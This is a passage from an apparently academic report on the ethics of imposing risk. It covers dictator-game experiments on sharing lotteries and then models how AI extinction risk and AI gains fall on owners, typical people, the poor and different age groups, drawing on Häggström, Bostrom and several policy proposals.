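One of the Maryland tasks is closer to the problem of who should be exposed to a risk. The dictator decided only who bore the risk, because each player's expected payoff was $5 whatever she chose. She could take $5 for certain and leave the other player with an even chance of $10 or nothing, or she could take the gamble herself and give the other player the certain $5. A choice midway between these gave each player an even chance of $2.50 or $7.50.

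The dictators' average choice was almost in the middle, but individual choices varied widely. Seventeen of the 76 chose the exact middle, and twelve took all the risk themselves. Those who had given more money in the ordinary game tended to be more willing to share risk, choosing closer to the middle. The recipients had expected the dictators to take less risk than they did.

Krawczyk and Le Lec describe two experiments from 2008 in which some people cared how expected payoffs were divided, but would pay to reduce only their own risk, not anyone else's. If this is typical, people may care that others have good prospects on average without caring much how uncertain those prospects are.

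### Lotteries as an excuse

Two further tasks in Maryland suggest that dictators also used lotteries as an excuse for selfishness. In both, each token the dictator kept was worth 10 cents for certain, while each token she gave away increased the recipient's chance of winning a prize. In one version, each token given away added 2 percentage points to the recipient's chance of winning $5. Giving away fifty tokens therefore guaranteed both players $5, as an even split did in the ordinary game.

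Even so, only 9 dictators chose the even split, compared with 17 in the ordinary game. The number who gave nothing also fell, from 38 to 30, so more people gave a little.

In *Dictating the Risk*, a comment on the Maryland study, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) offer an explanation. Recipients learned only how much money they had received. Someone who received $2 could be fairly sure that the dictator had chosen to send that amount, but someone who received nothing couldn't tell whether the dictator was selfish or a lottery had gone badly. Psychologists call this "moral wiggle room". A dictator who would be ashamed to send $2 instead of $5 can send a 40 per cent chance of $5, and the recipient will never learn what the odds were.

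They also point out that recipients may dislike risk and so value a 1 per cent chance of $10 at less than 10 cents. A dictator who cares only about prospects might then reasonably give fewer tokens when tokens are chances. This weakens the Maryland evidence against the ex ante view, although risk aversion can't explain why so few people chose the even split that involved no risk.

Brock and colleagues mention a similar result from James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim. In that experiment, either the dictator or chance set the payment, and the recipient couldn't tell which. Dictators typically chose the same amount that chance would have set.

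In Amsterdam, the other player did learn what the dictator had chosen in the round that counted. That removed the excuse, but dictators might then give a token or two just to make a good impression. Krawczyk and Le Lec accept that this might explain some of the small gifts in the single draw. One experiment probably can't avoid both problems, since the recipient either knows what the dictator did or doesn't.

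Krawczyk and Le Lec fixed the roles from the start, partly to rule out another excuse for taking everything. Some experimenters ask everyone to choose as if they were the dictator and assign the roles by lot afterwards. A player can then think that taking everything is fair, because the other person had the same chance of becoming the dictator. This excuse resembles Harsanyi's reply that nature has already held a lottery.

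People may also favour a gamble because they have less than others. Grimm, Kocher and colleagues (2020), in *Sharing or gambling?*, found that people in a socially unfavourable position took more risk than when they made the same decision alone, while people in a favourable position changed their behaviour little or not at all. So someone with the smaller share may ask for a coin toss because she wants a chance to catch up, whether or not she thinks the toss is fair.

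### Changing the result afterwards

If people saw an equal chance as a full substitute for an equal share, they would leave the result of a fair gamble alone. *Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) examined whether people would redistribute money after the outcome of a risk was known. Many participants considered only the opportunities people had beforehand, but most favoured some redistribution. This was true both of participants with money at stake and of impartial spectators, who are closer to Diamond's planner.

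Many participants also distinguished inequalities due to luck from those due to choice. If two people take the same gamble and one wins $20 while the other gets nothing, luck alone explains the gap. If one person instead takes a safe $8 while the other gambles and wins $20, their choices explain part of it. We cannot distinguish these cases using any of the formulas that combine equal chances with equal outcomes, whatever the weights, unless we add a description of how people came to face their risks. The formulas therefore leave out responsibility, which mattered to many participants.

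People can consistently want to redistribute money after a draw and support tossing a coin for a kidney, because money can still be divided afterwards and a kidney can't. On Broome's theory, a chance only partly satisfies a claim, so we should expect people to prefer equal shares where they are possible.

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports a more awkward result. Its subjects most commonly chose the ex ante fair option beforehand and switched to the ex post fair option afterwards. In the case of Albert and Bob, who will both go blind without treatment, a planner like these subjects would pick the risky treatment, which gives both men the same prospects. Once she learned that it would cure Albert and leave Bob blind, she would switch to the safe treatment, because it leaves a smaller gap between them.

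Andreoni and colleagues consider two explanations. If only consequences matter, the planner is inconsistent over time. But she may be following a rule, such as choosing whatever is fairest at the moment of choice. In that case she hasn't changed her mind, because the same rule leads to different choices at different times. Machina's mother also appeals to more than consequences, but she does so to defend keeping to the result of the toss.

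Even if the rule is consistent, it can keep the planner from giving people real chances, which requires being willing to let someone lose. Suppose she would also switch to the safe treatment if she learned that the risky one was going to cure Bob. Both men then always get the safe treatment, which leaves Albert slightly impaired and Bob almost blind. Bob never had any chance of a cure, so the equal prospects that attracted her to the risky treatment were an illusion.

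### From attitudes to fairness

These experiments are more relevant to some of the report's cases than to others. The single draw resembles the hospital with one kidney, since somebody will get the prize and only the recipient is undecided. The factory case is different because the owner could have avoided creating any danger, and a dictator who shares her chances of €20 is not judging whether equal chances would justify putting anyone at risk.

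The dictators in Amsterdam and Maryland were also mostly or entirely students, dividing modest winnings they didn't have when they arrived. People may judge differently when they could lose something they already have. When the loser would die, they may care more about equal chances, or they may care less because they would rather save whoever they can. A student's willingness to give away a 13 per cent chance of €20 is weak evidence of how people would judge in either case.

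Better evidence about people's attitudes would not settle whether those attitudes are right. Half of the Maryland dictators kept all the money in the ordinary game, but that doesn't show that keeping it all is fair. Impartial spectators are better guides because they have nothing to gain, but they can still make the same mistake. If most people revise the result of a fair gamble, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can say that these people corrected their first choice once they had full information, while Machina's mother can say that they took something from the winner. Both sides accept that people change their minds but disagree about which choice was right.

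## Equal exposure to AI catastrophe and concentrated gains from AI

If an advanced AI system killed everyone, its developers would die too. They can therefore argue that the risk is fair because they and their families face it on the same terms as everyone else. A factory owner who pollutes a distant town can't make that argument. The risk is fully equal if only survival is at stake, but like the chemical plant's owner and neighbour, people who live through the arrival of advanced AI may gain very different amounts from it.

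Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift and asks his passengers whether he should jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver would share this risk, but that hardly makes the jump fair to a passenger who said no. Häggström thinks AI developers have even more reason for restraint, because they have no reliable estimate of the risk and they endanger eight billion people, almost none of whom they have asked for permission. He accepts that AI might do far more good than saving five minutes, so it matters who would benefit.

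### The same risk for three people

Suppose that developing advanced AI carries a 5 per cent chance of killing everybody and otherwise improves every survivor's life. Count the life each person would have without AI as 1, and death as 0. If AI goes well, the owner of an AI company gains 0.5, a typical person gains 0.04 and a poor person gains 0.01. AI then changes each person's expected well-being by

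0.95 × gain − 0.05.

| | Gain if AI goes well | Expected change | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.5 | +0.425 | 33% |
| Typical person | 0.04 | −0.012 | 3.8% |
| Poor person | 0.01 | −0.0405 | 0.99% |

Only the owner gains enough to break even, which requires a gain of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. For someone with forty years left, that is roughly two more years of equally good life.

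The last column gives the risk at which each person would be indifferent. Häggström discusses a similar figure, the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls their Faust parameter. Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent. In the model, the typical person would accept a 2 per cent risk and the poor person would refuse it, even though they agree about the facts and value their lives equally.

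Häggström adds that nobody should apply such a figure separately to each new AI model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

The 5 per cent is an illustration, but some experts would call it low. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, though not all of that risk is a risk of death. Individual estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10 to 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, the owner in the model would still expect to gain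 0.125, while the poor person would expect to lose almost a quarter of the value of her life.

The developers' own exposure gives some protection, since the owner would refuse a risk above 33 per cent, but not much. As AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains, most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, so anyone who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is best for society, even if she dislikes the idea of extinction as much as they do.

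### What each test implies

The risk passes the test of equal chances, because each person has a 5 per cent chance of death, but it fails the test of equal prospects. Without AI, all three have an expected well-being of 1. With AI, expected well-being is 1.425 for the owner, 0.988 for the typical person and about 0.96 for the poor person.

Broome's rule that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength gives different answers for different claims. AI resembles the machine that might explode and kill both workers. Everyone has an equal claim not to be killed, and developing AI treats these claims equally because it exposes everyone to the same risk. But only leaving AI undeveloped is sure to satisfy them all.

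People may also have claims to the gains, possibly because they all stake their lives at the same odds. If Anna and Beta should share a project's proceeds according to the days each worked, then perhaps people who contribute equal risks should receive equal shares. The owner can reply that she also contributed money and effort, which strengthens her claim. But the gains in the table would be proportional to their claims only if hers were fifty times as strong as the poor person's.

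The risk also fails Hansson's requirement that a system of risk-taking should work to the advantage of each person exposed, because two of the three expect to lose.

Under a mixed criterion with the square-root measure, developing AI scores 1.115 both ex ante and ex post, compared with 1 for not developing it. The ex ante and ex post scores are equal because everyone shares the same fate and death counts as 0, so each person's prospect is 95 per cent of what they get if AI goes well. Changing the weight on outcomes therefore makes no difference. Developing AI ranks higher because the owner's large gain makes up for the losses of the two people out of three who have good reason to refuse the risk.

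Suppose instead that the three share the total gain equally, so that each survivor gains 0.183 and expects to be 0.124 better off.

| Test | Gains of 0.5, 0.04 and 0.01 | Same total shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | Passes | Passes |
| Equal prospects | Fails | Passes |
| Claims not to be killed, equally satisfied | Passes | Passes |
| Claims not to be killed, fully satisfied | Fails | Fails |
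| Claims to the gains, satisfied in proportion | Fails | Passes if the claims are equal |
| Advantage to each exposed person | Fails | Passes |
| Equal mix of ex ante and ex post scores | Passes (1.115) | Passes (1.124) |

Sharing the gains therefore answers most of the objections, but not the objection that people have a claim not to be exposed to such a risk without their agreement, however much they stand to gain.

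### When owners are few

The model makes AI look better than it should by assuming that one person in three is an owner. If the rest of the population is split evenly between typical and poor people, the total expected gain is positive only when owners make up at least 5.8 per cent of the population. A planner who uses the square-root measure accepts AI only when they make up at least 6.4 per cent. With one owner in a thousand, AI scores 0.974 on that measure, so she rejects it.

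Sharing doesn't automatically help in that case. If everyone had an equal share of the total gain in well-being, each would gain about 0.025, less than half of what they need. But owners would be giving up money, which is usually worth more to people who have less of it. For everyone to break even, an owner's money would have to do about sixty times as much good for the others as for her, which isn't absurd if she is a billionaire.

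Economic models that use a single person to represent everyone can hide this problem. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what such a person would choose if AI might bring either extinction or enormous wealth. They find that she would spend a great deal to reduce the risk and would sometimes prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human labour. That conclusion can change only if extra consumption can improve life at a given moment without limit.

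This is a strong result against taking the risk, because it doesn't depend on anyone being left out of the gains. But if a representative individual favoured AI, it wouldn't follow that everyone should accept it. In the society of three, she would gain the average of 0.183 and take the risk, although two of the people she represents expect to lose.

### Why nobody can pay afterwards

*Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) lists liability among the responsibilities of people who decide to take risks, along with being accountable and open to blame. A court can make a company pay damages when it injures somebody, but extinction would leave nobody to pay damages, receive them or demand an explanation.

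People must therefore receive any compensation before the risk, or afterwards if they survive. To break even, the typical person needs a benefit worth 0.012 of a life in advance, and the poor person needs one worth 0.0405. If the benefit comes afterwards, these figures rise to 0.0126 and 0.0426, because each person has a 5 per cent chance of dying before receiving it. In the society of three, the owner could provide both of the later benefits with about 11 per cent of her gain.

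Paying people in advance gives them something even if they later die, but they have to enjoy it before the catastrophe. Suppose the poor person has forty years left and the catastrophe would come in two years. She would then need the equivalent of 1.6 extra years of life before it happens, so each of those two years would have to be about 80 per cent better than usual. It is hard to see what anyone could give her to make them that much better.

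Paying survivors is more practical because successful AI would create the wealth to pay them. Like the manager's bonus to the surviving worker, these payments do nothing for anyone who has died, but they can still improve every person's prospect.

Sharing the gains from AI after it succeeds depends on its owners keeping a promise. By then, they will no longer need anyone's agreement and may have a great deal of power to refuse. People therefore need an enforceable right to their share before the risk begins, even if most of the money arrives later.

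### Proposals for sharing the wealth

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would create such a right for Americans. The bill would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The threshold is $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). A public fund would hold the shares, worth an estimated $7 trillion, and pay a 5 per cent annual dividend, giving everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

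The timing is good by the standard above, because the public would own the stock before anyone knew how AI turned out, and payments could start soon. The amount is less impressive. Even if well-being rose in proportion to income, $1,000 a year would by itself provide the break-even gain of 0.053 only to people living on less than $19,000 a year. The dividend is also uncertain. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, seem to have struggled to turn a profit.

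The larger problem is that the fund would pay only people living in the United States, about 4 per cent of the world's population, while a catastrophe would kill everyone. If the fund divided the same total among all eight billion people, each would receive about $44 a year.

In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) makes the milder proposal of giving every American a capital account, funded partly with shares in AI companies and beginning with children and the workers most exposed to AI. It wants these accounts to start before disruption is visible, since their value takes time to grow. That delay also makes them poor advance compensation for a risk of extinction, because they mainly benefit survivors, and someone who dies before her account has grown will have gained little from it.

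OpenAI's plans are less definite. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI released them on April 6. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, they include a public wealth fund for every citizen, even those with no investments. The Decoder also lists higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on earnings from AI. OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), presents the plans as ways of "ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone", but it calls them "early and exploratory" and gives nobody an enforceable claim.

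The idea has support across party lines. Prospect reports that President Trump has talked of AI executives "giving back something to the public", and Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President Vance says Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). But national funds would leave out people in countries with no large AI companies to tax, where many of the world's poorest people live.

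These proposals mostly address inequality and lost jobs, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not compensating people for a risk of death. But they do show that developers are far from being able to say that everyone exposed to the risk will share the gains.

### How unequal the gains might be

Nobody knows how realistic 0.5, 0.04 and 0.01 are. Investors in AI have done well so far. Prospect reports that seven technology companies with large investments in AI make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of the largest companies on the US stock market, up from just over a fifth in 2022. Much of this wealth is in shares that haven't been sold, and their prices could fall.

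Workers' prospects are less clear. Anthropic cites American evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. It also cites forecasts that range from modest growth to a doubling of output while wages collapse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries about an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". A worker could lose in that economy even if AI goes well in every other way. If such an economy left her life 5 per cent worse, the risk would reduce her expected well-being by almost 0.1.

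Patients could be the main exception. Amodei expects AI's biggest humanitarian benefits to come from medicine, including drugs for diseases that have no successful treatment yet. If AI doubled the remaining life of a patient with such a disease, her gain would be 1 and her expected change +0.9, more than twice the owner's. Cheap cures could also benefit many poor people more than a dividend would.

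This is the best reason to doubt the model's figures, but so far it is mostly a hope, and Amodei's company would profit if people shared it. A new drug also has to reach patients. Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulators, although he wants to shorten that, and then someone has to pay for them.

The owner's gain of 0.5 may also be too high, because a larger fortune may add very little to a rich person's life. If she gained only 0.05, she would expect to lose slightly from the risk, and nobody in the model would have a selfish reason to take it. Real owners may still want to take it because they value power or achievement, or believe they are helping humanity. But the poor person's equal exposure to the risk doesn't give her a reason to share those aims.

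### Whether everyone is equally exposed

The equal 5 per cent covers only disasters that kill everyone. Amodei thinks AI could help people make biological weapons that threaten millions, and that its ability to break into computer systems already endangers banks and critical infrastructure. Attacks like these would kill some people but not others, and someone with savings and good medical care would probably have a better chance of surviving. Growiec and Prettner leave misuse and accidents out of their model and say that the total risk is therefore higher than their analysis assumes.

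Suppose the poor person also faces a separate 1 per cent chance of dying in an accident or attack that wouldn't affect the owner. Her expected loss rises from 0.0405 to about 0.05, while the owner's prospect stays the same. The owner could still truthfully say that they share the risk of extinction, but that risk is only part of the danger the poor person faces.

Everyday AI risks are often shared much less equally than the risk of extinction. Douglas and colleagues point out that passengers in self-driving taxis have chosen to ride, but other road users, like the residents of Chandler, have no such choice. *AI and the falling sky* argues more broadly that talk of extinction diverts attention from the fair distribution of AI's immediate risks and benefits, especially among historically disadvantaged groups. This doesn't show that the risk of extinction is small, but developers who say that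 everyone faces the same risk have chosen the AI risk for which that claim is closest to true.

### Who decides for everyone

For any risk, Douglas and colleagues ask who decides to take it, who benefits and who is exposed. If one party decides and benefits while another is exposed, the first party has a motive to be careless. They call this a negative externality, and an AI company that endangers only other people is a clear example.

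The owners of a company that risks human extinction are exposed to the danger too, which removes some of the motive for carelessness. But the other people at risk still depend on a decision they can't control. Douglas and colleagues, building on Maheshwari and Nyholm's account of domination, think such dependence becomes domination unless laws or enforceable duties limit what the decision makers can do. The owners' exposure isn't such a limit, just as two drunk drivers' shared danger doesn't stop them from dominating each other.

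William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher (not the philosopher who defends weighted lotteries), says that when OpenAI was drafting its rules for dangerous models, a senior executive asked whether the company might ever want to release one at the highest level of risk. OpenAI then committed not to, but its chief executive still had the main say over whether a model was safe enough. Saunders thinks people who make such decisions should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, by involving the public, people outside the United States, and people without money or power at stake.

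Häggström considers whether AI developers need everyone's informed consent, as doctors need a patient's. He sees the same problem with individual vetoes as Hansson does, so he asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In August 2025, he thought that neither condition was met.

Opinion polls are a poor substitute. In an older poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 31 per cent expected more harm. Fortune describes Americans in June 2026 as increasingly disillusioned with AI. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that most Americans think AI companies should hand over half their stock. Häggström cites polls suggesting that a silent majority in the West wants to slow the race towards superintelligence.

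Someone can expect more good than harm from AI and still refuse a 5 per cent chance of death. She can also want a share of AI companies without accepting the risk they create, just as a factory's neighbour might want compensation and still want the factory closed.

A real vote can answer the objection that a few developers are deciding for everybody, but it doesn't ensure that the decision works to each person's advantage. In the society of three, people voting for their own interests would reject the risk by two votes to one. If the typical person's gain rose from 0.04 to 0.06, her expected change would become +0.007 and the risk would win by two to one, even though the poor person would expect to lose as much as before. An American election would also give no vote to most of the people at risk.

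### People who lose if AI waits

So far the model has assumed that nobody is in danger without AI. Aaronson defends his 2 per cent by pointing out that many other things threaten humanity, and that AI might save us from them. Suppose everyone faces a 2 per cent chance of extinction from other causes, which successful AI would remove. Without AI, each person's expected well-being is then 0.98 instead of 1. The typical person expects 0.988 with AI, so she should now accept it. The poor person expects about 0.96, so she should still refuse. She should accept only if the danger that AI removes is greater than 4.05 per cent.

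This is a serious argument, but it counts only the dangers that AI would reduce. If AI made pandemics or wars more likely, that would shift the comparison against AI.

Waiting also has more definite victims. If AI would cure a disease next year, some patients will die because of a delay. They can ask why their lives should count for less than lives that AI might endanger. One answer is that developers have a stronger duty not to kill people than to invent cures for them. Another is that delay could save more lives. Suppose 40 million patients would die because of the delay, but the chance of extinction would fall from 5 to 1 per cent. With eight billion people at risk, that lower chance would prevent 320 million deaths on average. The typical person would then expect to gain about 0.03 from AI, and the poor person would almost break even.

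A delay might not reduce the risk by much, or at all. Developers also say that if they stop, someone else will carry on. If that is true, a company that stops alone gives up its gains and protects nobody. But every company can say the same about the others, so the argument can't excuse them collectively for a risk they could avoid by agreement. Saunders thinks developers should at least seriously try to negotiate, which takes few resources compared with racing.

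He also thinks that anyone who imposes a serious risk on others needs overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits only slightly greater than the losses would not be enough, though he suggests that benefits ten times as great might be. In the original model, nobody's expected benefit reaches ten times their expected loss. The ratio is 9.5 for the owner, 0.76 for the typical person and 0.19 for the poor person.

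In statements of June 2026, Amodei and Anthropic accept that governments may need to slow some things down. Amodei wants independent tests of the most powerful models, and he wants governments to have the power to block dangerous ones. He also wants regulators to approve medicines faster, so that safety rules for AI don't hold up its benefits. Faster approval is a sensible way to reduce the harm to patients from caution about AI, provided that the cures don't require the most dangerous models.

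Anthropic would also support rules to manage the pace of job losses if unemployment reached about 10 per cent. It says the rules must apply to every company, because one that slows down alone would lose its market to the rest. But unemployment is a poor warning of extinction, which could come while most people still have jobs. The right time to slow down also depends on how long people can wait, which is less for a patient with a year to live than for a healthy child.

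## Unequal stakes across ages and life prospects in a shared AI extinction risk

The owner, the typical person and the poor person in the previous section's model each stake one life, and the model values every life at 1. This ignores how many more years a healthy child stands to lose than a patient with a year to live. A 5 per cent chance of death means an expected loss of three and a half years for a child with seventy years ahead of her, six months for an old person with ten years left, and about eighteen days for the patient.

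The patient may also have the most to gain, because she will soon die without a new treatment. So people who face the same chance of death can have reason to want opposite policies, even if they are equally rich and agree on all the facts.

### An operation on everyone at once

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He leaves the interests of future people for another paper. He thinks rapid AI development is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, to which critics often compare it. A patient who refuses the operation will probably die within months. The operation may kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. Without superintelligence, he says, everyone now alive is on course to die within a few decades, and about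 170,000 people die every day.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level for healthy people in their early twenties. That implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everybody immediately, it raises life expectancy when

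(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily and that the model doesn't show a 97 per cent risk to be acceptable. The model leaves out how gains and losses are distributed, and the possibility that an extra year is worth less to someone who already has centuries ahead. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, even though the toss leaves their life expectancy unchanged.

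One reader objects that the model would equally favour killing 97 per cent of people at random so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replies that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance. He adds that the random killing would give people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, and some egalitarians care about outcomes. Ex post egalitarians prefer a common fate for this reason, but it seems too weak here, because the random killing would always leave 240 million people alive, while the common fate would have a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone.

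### Break-even risk by age

The average of 40 years also hides the disagreement between young and old. Suppose that success adds only 20 years to each person's life, perhaps because AI cures many diseases but doesn't stop ageing. Someone with L years left breaks even when (1 − x)(L + 20) = L, so the highest risk worth taking is

x = 20/(L + 20).

The table compares this with the case where success gives everyone 1,400 years. In the last column, each year is worth 3 per cent less than the year before, which is the middle discount rate in Bostrom's later models.

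| | Years left without AI | Success adds 20 years | Success gives 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill patient | 1 | 95% | 99.9% | 97% |
| Old person | 10 | 67% | 99.3% | 76% |
| Average person | 40 | 33% | 97.1% | 44% |
| Child | 70 | 22% | 95% | 31% |

If success adds 20 years and the risk is 30 per cent, the old person's expected remaining life rises from 10 years to 21, while the child's falls from 70 to 63. With 1,400 years on offer, they nearly agree on how much risk to accept, because what either has left is tiny by comparison, but they disagree again if they discount future years.

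The last column probably understates the inequality. Bostrom's model assumes that a person has the same chance of dying every year, which describes childhood poorly. If the child were certain to live for exactly seventy more years, she would accept a risk of only about 10 per cent.

People of the same age can also disagree about how much risk to accept. If each year after success would be twice as good as a year now, the average person who gains 20 years would accept a risk of 67 per cent instead of 33. Bostrom therefore thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

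### One date for everyone

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom derives the launch date that gives the highest life expectancy:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)].

Here p is the risk of extinction if we launch now, r is the rate at which that risk falls, and m and n are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, we should launch immediately. Bostrom sets m at 1/40 for everybody. If we use 1/L instead, and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people want these dates:

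| Years left | Risk now is 5% | Risk now is 20% | Risk now is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Now | Now | 4 months |
| 40 | Now | 8 months | 9 years |
| 70 | Now | 5 years | 14 years |

At an extinction risk of 5 per cent, everyone agrees on a date, but only because the formula assumes that everyone will get 1,400 years of life. At higher risks, no single date suits everyone.

A late pause would reduce the conflict. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he suggests developing it quickly and then waiting a few months or years before using it widely. If he is right, an old person would get more safety for each year she waits than she would from a slowdown today. But a developer with a finished system and close competitors may find it very hard to wait.

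### Who counts as worse off

Bostrom argues that prioritarians should favour an earlier AI launch, because the worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick can't wait for better odds. Poor people can also expect to die sooner than rich people. Populations in poor countries are younger, which narrows the gap in average years remaining but, he says, doesn't close it.

It is less clear whether a child or an old person is worse off. Bostrom considers four ways to decide.

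| Measure | Who counts as worse off | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Years remaining | The old and the gravely ill | Earlier |
| Years already lived | The young | Later |
| Total lifespan | People whose whole lives would be shortest without AI | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Full cup | People who may die before about seventy | Much later |

He rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years so far. If we count total lifespan instead, their claims are equal.

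Bostrom expects people now aged about eighty to have the shortest lives in rich countries, so comparing people by total lifespan favours an earlier AI launch there. Younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress, and the very oldest have already lived longer. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the pattern harder to work out.

On the full cup view, dying before about seventy is bad for a person, but living much longer adds little. This reduces the value of successful AI and gives more weight to the young, who could lose years that the old have already had. Bostrom thinks the view owes much of its appeal to the illness and loneliness that often come with old age now, which successful AI might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged eighty or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent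 health. This is good evidence that old people value more life, although it doesn't show that another year matters as much to them as it does to a child.

Bostrom weights people by the total lifespan they would have without AI, but a prioritarian or an egalitarian who judges final outcomes must also consider how long people will have lived if the launch fails. Suppose that without AI, a 15-year-old has 70 years left and a 75-year-old has ten. Both would live to 85, so Bostrom's measure gives neither extra weight. But if AI kills everyone tomorrow, the 15-year-old will have had 60 fewer years of life than the 75-year-old.

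Suppose success would add 20 years to each life. A planner who adds up years will accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. If she instead uses the square-root measure from earlier sections and averages over the outcomes, she will accept up to 41 per cent when she applies the measure to the years each person has left, but only 30 per cent when she applies it to whole lifetimes. Whole lifetimes seem the better basis for judging inequality, since a person of 75 has not been unlucky just because most of her life is behind her. So a concern for the worse off doesn't clearly favour haste. Extinction would also be an unequal outcome, because people would die at different ages.

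### Fair innings

The full cup argument resembles the fair innings argument, which the philosopher John Harris discussed in 1985 and the economist Alan Williams explored in 1997. Bostrom distinguishes the full cup, a claim about how much good another year does someone, from fair innings, which is usually a claim about fairness. On the fair innings view, someone who dies at thirty misses what most people get, so a thirty-year-old should have priority for treatment over someone who has already lived a normal lifespan, even if both would enjoy the extra years equally. Bostrom adds that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be longer too.

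His evidence about hospital patients therefore counts only against the full cup argument. A defender of fair innings can agree that an 80-year-old has good reason to want another decade and still give priority to a child.

Fair innings is harder to apply to AI, because success would change what counts as a normal lifespan. If the launch fails, the 15-year-old loses more than half a century of what is now a normal lifespan, and the 75-year-old loses none. But if we wait and the launch later succeeds, someone who died at 85 just before it will have missed centuries of life that her neighbours go on to enjoy. She could call that unfair, but her complaint seems weaker than the 15-year-old's, because she lived as long as almost anyone before her.

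### Who would get the extra years

All these calculations assume that everybody who survives gets the longer life. The LessWrong forum user smith sfu ca asks why we should expect this. Rich people might keep the new medicine for themselves, some countries might have no access to it, and it might spread slowly. In the extreme case, if only about 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and the break-even risk would be about 0.001 per cent.

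A less extreme case is more worrying, because the average hides how unevenly the gains are spread. If one person in ten gets 1,400 years and the rest gain nothing, average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 176. The model then supports any risk below 77 per cent, although nine people in ten have no reason to accept any risk.

Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country and participants in a successful launch might gain more than others, but he leaves such differences out of his paper. This is a serious gap in his argument about the worse off, because poor people have the most to gain from AI only if its benefits reach them. In the previous section's model, the poor person gained least and so accepted the smallest risk.

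The model also leaves out fates worse than death. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worries that powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Others reply that rulers whose machines do everything better would have no economic use for servants. That removes one motive for oppression, but cruelty and the desire to dominate would remain.

The possibility of a long, terrible life matters most to the people whom Bostrom describes as having little to lose. If AI kills everyone, a patient with a year to live loses that year. But medicine that can prolong good lives can also prolong terrible ones. A 1 per cent chance of living for 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, would cancel out fourteen expected years of ordinary life.

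A third objection is that medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would justify a longer wait. If ageing became 90 per cent slower within five years, fewer people would die during a fifty-year wait than during a ten-year wait at the current rate of ageing. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. The possibility gives a child another reason to wait, because she has seventy years in which it might happen, but it gives the patient almost none.

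### Children, grandchildren and consent

Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that most people care about more than how long they themselves will live. They also want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replies that grandparents may accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want an earlier launch to save their parents and grandparents. He thinks the two effects might roughly cancel out.

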